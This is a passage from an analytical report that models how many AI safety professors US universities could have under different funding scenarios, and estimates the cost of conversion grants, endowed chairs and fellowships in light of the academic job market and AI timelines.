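The second scenario adds five conversions a year, which is cautious compared with the growth of algorithmic fairness. That field held its first workshop in 2014 and had between 35 and 110 professors with dedicated funding in the early 2020s. It therefore gained 5 to 16 professors a year, most of whom had moved from other subjects or won general posts.

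In the third scenario, donors also pay for five new posts a year, starting in the third year. The first two years allow time to negotiate the gifts, get universities' approval and find candidates. MIT filled only about three of its shared computing posts a year, so the five would probably have to be spread across several universities.

| Scenario | Now | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
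| New PhDs only | 60 | 58 | 57 |
| Plus five conversions a year | 60 | 83 | 105 |
| Plus five funded posts a year from year three | 60 | 98 | 145 |

Over the ten years of the second scenario, 50 professors convert, 27 or 28 PhDs from the field get posts, and about 32 professors leave. In the formula, the converts' students start graduating immediately, although a doctorate takes five years or more. But these students add only seven or eight professors, and without them the total would still be nearly 100.

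The third scenario assumes that the funded posts go to people who wouldn't otherwise have become safety professors. If half went to people who would have found a post anyway, the total would be about 125.

Even 145 professors would be a small field. The President's advisory committee estimated that US universities had up to 250 computer security specialists in 2005, and there was still a severe shortage. At the rates in the third scenario, AI safety would take about 22 years to reach 250. Reaching 250 in ten years would require about 20 conversions or funded posts a year.

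### Which assumption matters most?

The next table changes one assumption of the second scenario at a time.

| Change | Professors after 10 years |
|---|---|
| None | 105 |
| 4% of PhDs become professors | 93 |
| 15% of PhDs become professors | 135 |
| 8% of professors leave each year | 78 |
| No conversions | 57 |
| 15 conversions a year | 203 |
| 30 professors at the start | 77 |
| 120 professors at the start | 162 |

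Conversions make the most difference. Each extra conversion a year adds almost ten professors by the end of the decade, whereas doubling the share of PhDs who become professors adds about 30 in total. The departure rate is also somewhat worrying, since several of the field's early professors have already gone to AI companies or started non-profits.

The starting number of professors is the least certain input. ICLR and ICML accepted 999 papers on AI safety in 2026. If the 60 people on the list had supervised all of them, they would have averaged almost 17 each. Companies and non-profits wrote some, but many must have come from professors who aren't on the list. Someone who counts every professor with a recent paper on interpretability or robustness could reasonably start with several hundred.

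Many of the professors in the broad count have probably moved only part of their research to safety. Someone who spends a third of their time on safety might supervise one safety student while the rest of the group works on something else, so it would take three such people to do the work of one full-time safety professor. The broad count is also probably less stable than a count of full-time safety professors, because those who work on safety part-time might drop it if another subject became more fashionable.

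### A smaller market with more AI in it

These scenarios use average rates, but academic hiring has been getting worse. In 2025, the number of tenure-track faculty fell at every rank, and computing departments filled 360 of the 477 tenured and tenure-track posts they tried to fill, leaving about a quarter empty. Wills's *Outcomes of Advertised Computer Science Faculty Searches for 2022* found that departments filled about three-quarters of their posts that year too.

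When departments explained why a post of any kind was still empty, 46% said that candidates had turned down their offers, and only 21% said that they hadn't found anyone suitable. Some of those candidates presumably had a better offer from another university or a company. A funder could therefore gain a professor by making the university's offer more attractive, without creating a new post.

However, fewer departments are advertising. Academic Jobs reports that 311 institutions advertised tenure-track posts for 2026, compared with 423 in Wills's count for 2024. It also claims that nearly half the posts were in AI-related fields, but that figure includes security posts, and AI alone accounted for 29%.

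AI's larger share of faculty posts protects safety researchers from most of the decline but doesn't improve their chances. Between 2024 and 2026, the number of AI posts fell by about 8%, while posts in all other areas fell by about 40%. But more people are competing for the AI posts. Departments that report consistently awarded 16% more computer science doctorates in 2025 than the year before. If AI's share of those doctorates stayed the same, there are now about a quarter more new AI PhDs for each AI post.

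A post with "AI" in its title may also have little to do with safety. Harvard's science division is running at least five AI-related searches despite a hiring freeze. Gerstein and Mahajan (2026), in *Harvard Science Division Launches Five AI-Related Faculty Searches*, report that the dean of science chose the theme because he thought it was the division's only chance to get new posts within a year. The people hired will apply AI to subjects such as statistics and the life sciences. Someone who studies deception in language models might suit one of the two statistics posts, but probably none of the others.

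Johns Hopkins University's engineering school is a better prospect. In an undated advertisement on the ACM's job board, the school says it hired 22 tenure-track professors in AI the previous year and plans to add 150 tenure-track professors in total. Its hiring areas include the governance and ethics of AI, and the security and safety of autonomous systems. If one in ten of the 150 posts went to an AI safety researcher, the school would gain 15 AI safety professors, as many as three years of conversions in the second scenario.

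Philosophy departments offer another route. *Universities Have Gone on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree* (Palmer, 2026) describes rapidly growing demand for philosophers of AI in an otherwise terrible job market for the humanities. These posts could suit people who work on what goals an AI system should have, but philosophers seldom supervise the computing students needed for technical safety research.

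The outlook for the next few years is poor because departments are losing students. Preliminary figures in Rembert's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* show that undergraduate computer science programmes lost 18.4% of their students in two years and graduate programmes lost 27.1%. Higher Ed Dive reports that universities continued to lay off staff and faculty in 2026, as many expected deficits the following year.

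Even so, departments told the Computing Research Association that they expected to have 18.7% more assistant professors within two years. That forecast looks optimistic given the fall in advertised posts. A department that can't justify another post might still welcome one that a donor pays for, so donor-funded posts could be easier to arrange now than when universities were expanding.

The 15% fall in new doctoral enrolment in 2025 would barely change the scenarios. Even if every professor graduated 15% fewer PhDs from the first year, the PhDs-only scenario would end with 54 professors instead of 57. International applications rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, so there is no general shortage of people who want a computing doctorate.

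### What would each extra professor cost?

A funder could help professors switch to AI safety, offer awards to new PhDs who take faculty posts, endow chairs, pay for doctoral students, or provide shared computing. The table below gives rough estimates, followed by the assumptions behind them.

| Method | Cost per extra professor | Time until the professor starts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion grant | about $770,000 | about a year |
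| Award tied to a post | about $1 million | 1–2 years |
| Endowed chair | about $6 million | 2–4 years |
| Doctoral fellowships | about $6.6 million | 6–8 years |
| Shared computing | unknown | months, if it prompts conversions |

The conversion estimate assumes a grant like the Simons Foundation's for fairness theorists, which averages about $154,000 a year per investigator for five years. Conversion is the cheapest method because the university already pays the professor's salary. But most of the Simons theorists were probably working on fairness before they got the grant. If only half of the safety grants changed what professors worked on, the cost per extra professor would double from about $770,000 to about $1.5 million, which is still fairly cheap.

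Awards tied to a post follow Spafford's 1997 proposal. The $1 million is an assumed size, enough for about two doctoral students if each now costs $500,000. An award could help fill one of the many posts where candidates turn down the offer, but it has to be large enough to affect a candidate's decision. One computer science post on AAAI's careers site comes with a named professorship worth an extra $3,000 in salary and $5,000 for research each year for three years. That total of $24,000 is too small to make an AI company improve its offer.

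An endowed chair is expensive because the gift has to fund the position forever. If an endowment pays out 4% a year and a professor's salary and benefits cost $250,000, the chair needs $6.25 million, not counting money for students or equipment. A famous chair can cost far more, as Toronto's $20 million Hinton Chair did.

The advantage of a chair over a converted professor grows with time. If ten professors convert to AI safety this year and 4% leave the field annually, six or seven will remain in ten years. Ten chairs reserved for AI safety will all remain, provided the agreement defines the subject well. A vague agreement would let the university appoint someone who merely uses AI, and a very narrow one could force it to keep hiring in a topic nobody cares about by 2045.

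Doctoral fellowships cost about as much per professor as chairs do. If 7.6% of PhDs become professors in the field, a funder has to pay for about 13 doctorates to produce one professor, which costs $6.6 million in total. Careful selection could make this much cheaper. A law and economics programme placed 16 of its 33 fellows in academic posts, or about one professor for every two fellows. At the same cost per doctorate, that would be about $1 million per professor. The money spent on PhDs who don't become professors isn't wasted if they do safety research at a company, a non-profit or a government institute.

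Shared computing could lead a professor who can't afford to run experiments on large models to start working on safety. It could also help existing safety professors take on more students, although it doesn't pay anyone's salary. It can start quickly, because a funder can give researchers credits for a company's models without waiting for a hiring committee. Its effect on faculty numbers is hard to estimate, since nobody seems to have measured how many professors have changed subjects because of it.

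The third scenario, with 50 conversions and 40 funded posts, would cost about $290 million over ten years at these prices. That is less than the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025 alone. A donor could afford to more than double the number of safety professors. Whether that is the best use of the money depends a lot on when the donor expects powerful AI to arrive.

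### What if AI automates research first?

A student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 would finish in about 2032. After a two-year postdoc, they might become an assistant professor in 2034 and get tenure in 2040. OpenAI, in its post *Research acceleration* (2026), gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, about six months after the student would start graduate school.

Alignment research may change just as quickly, since reports of AI systems doing some of it had already appeared by 2026. If such systems become better than people at finding and fixing dangerous behaviour, a professor appointed in 2034 may have little left to discover. In that case, a funder would do better to spend its money now on people who can already do the work.

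OpenAI's date is a company's target, and other forecasts are much later. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) of 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with excellent forecasting records. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. By 2047 to 2050, the student who started in 2027 could have been a professor for 13 to 16 years. But the institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates AI progress.

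The two sets of dates also describe different things. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI system could automate a lot of AI research many years before it met that definition. So even someone who accepts the panel's median dates should allow for the possibility that safety research will have changed a lot by the time a new doctoral student becomes a professor.

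A funder can include this possibility in its cost estimates. Suppose it thinks there is a 40% chance that AI systems will have made human safety researchers unnecessary by 2034. The professors it gets from fellowships then have a 60% chance of being needed for research, which raises the expected cost per useful professor from $6.6 million to $11 million. If the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 is 5%, the expected cost per useful conversion rises only from $770,000 to about $810,000. Short timelines are therefore a strong argument for conversion grants over fellowships, and a weaker argument against funding universities at all.

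Another problem with the objection is that doctoral students produce research before they graduate. They write many of the papers in machine learning. A student who starts in 2027 could publish something useful in 2028 or 2029, perhaps by helping a professor who has just moved into safety.

Besides doing research, professors can check companies' research claims. If a company announces that its automated researcher has solved an alignment problem, someone outside the company needs to know enough to check. Tenured professors are well placed to do this because they keep their salaries even if the company dislikes their conclusions. AI systems that produce a lot of research would create more to check, and people might be reluctant to leave all the checking to similar systems.

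But professors can check a company's work only if the company gives them access, and non-profits and government institutes can often do independent reviews faster. Those organisations hire many of their staff from universities, though, so they too would struggle to hire if nobody trained new researchers.

Teaching and advising governments are better reasons to want professors if powerful AI is many years away. A course that starts in 2028 could reach students who become engineers, civil servants and judges in the 2030s. Governments also need advisers who don't work for the companies they may have to regulate, and bioethics shows how useful it can be to have such people ready before a crisis. If powerful AI arrives in 2028, most advisers will have to be people who are already experts, including professors who could move into AI safety next year.
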